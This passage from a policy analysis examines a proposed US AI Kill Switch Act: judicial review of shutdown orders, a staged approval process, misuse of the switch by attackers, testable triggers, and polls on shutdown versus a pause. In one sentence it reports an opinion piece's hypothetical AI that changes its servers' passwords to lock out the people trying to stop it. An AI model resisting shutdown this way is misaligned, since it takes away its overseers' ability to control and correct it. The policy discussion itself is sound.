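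The Act would be an improvement on such a letter because it lists grounds for an order, requires a report to Congress and lets the company go to court. But it would add a new power while leaving the old one in place, so an administration that disliked these conditions could avoid them by citing export law. Congress could prevent this by making the Act the only way to order a domestic shutdown.

Judicial review gives companies limited protection, because an order takes effect before a judge sees it and a case could easily last longer than the shutdown. Judges may also hesitate to overrule officials who cite secret intelligence. The main benefit of review may be that officials check the evidence more carefully before issuing an order they expect to defend in court.

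To reduce the risk of abuse without slowing the response much, lawmakers could let the Secretary throttle a system or suspend accounts immediately, but require a judge to approve a full shutdown within two or three days. Justified orders would then not have to wait for a court, and any mistaken order would end quickly. A judge would probably struggle to assess the technical evidence that fast, so the court would need its own experts on call.

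People other than officials could also misuse a kill switch. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Its title makes the stronger claim that a switch would cause a disaster, which could happen if an attacker used it to shut down systems that hospitals or power grids depended on. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider the risk that its measures might disrupt critical infrastructure, but it contains no explicit rules for protecting the switch against misuse.

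The effect of any of these laws would also depend on how it was carried out. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but it is much harder to establish what evidence should trigger it, who has authority to act and whether anyone has tested the procedure. A joint exercise between a developer and the department would answer some of these questions even before Congress passed a law.

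### What the polls asked

Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, supported requiring the kind of "guaranteed shutdown capability" in the bill. The wording of the question isn't in the announcement. If voters were asked about a guaranteed switch, they were judging something better than any law can provide, and they may have answered differently if the question had mentioned false alarms or losing a service for weeks.

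Klaassen and Frazier cite a Politico poll from September 2026, after that summer's incidents. Six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half favoured a pause in development.

A switch therefore seems more popular than a pause, although pollsters asked different groups different questions. This may be because a switch seems to have no downside, while a pause has an obvious one. The polls measure only support, so they can't show whether a switch would work in time or whether a pause would prevent more harm than it caused. A more informative survey would ask the same people to choose between the two with the drawbacks of each stated, for example three weeks without their usual AI service after a false alarm, or a year's delay before they could use a better one.
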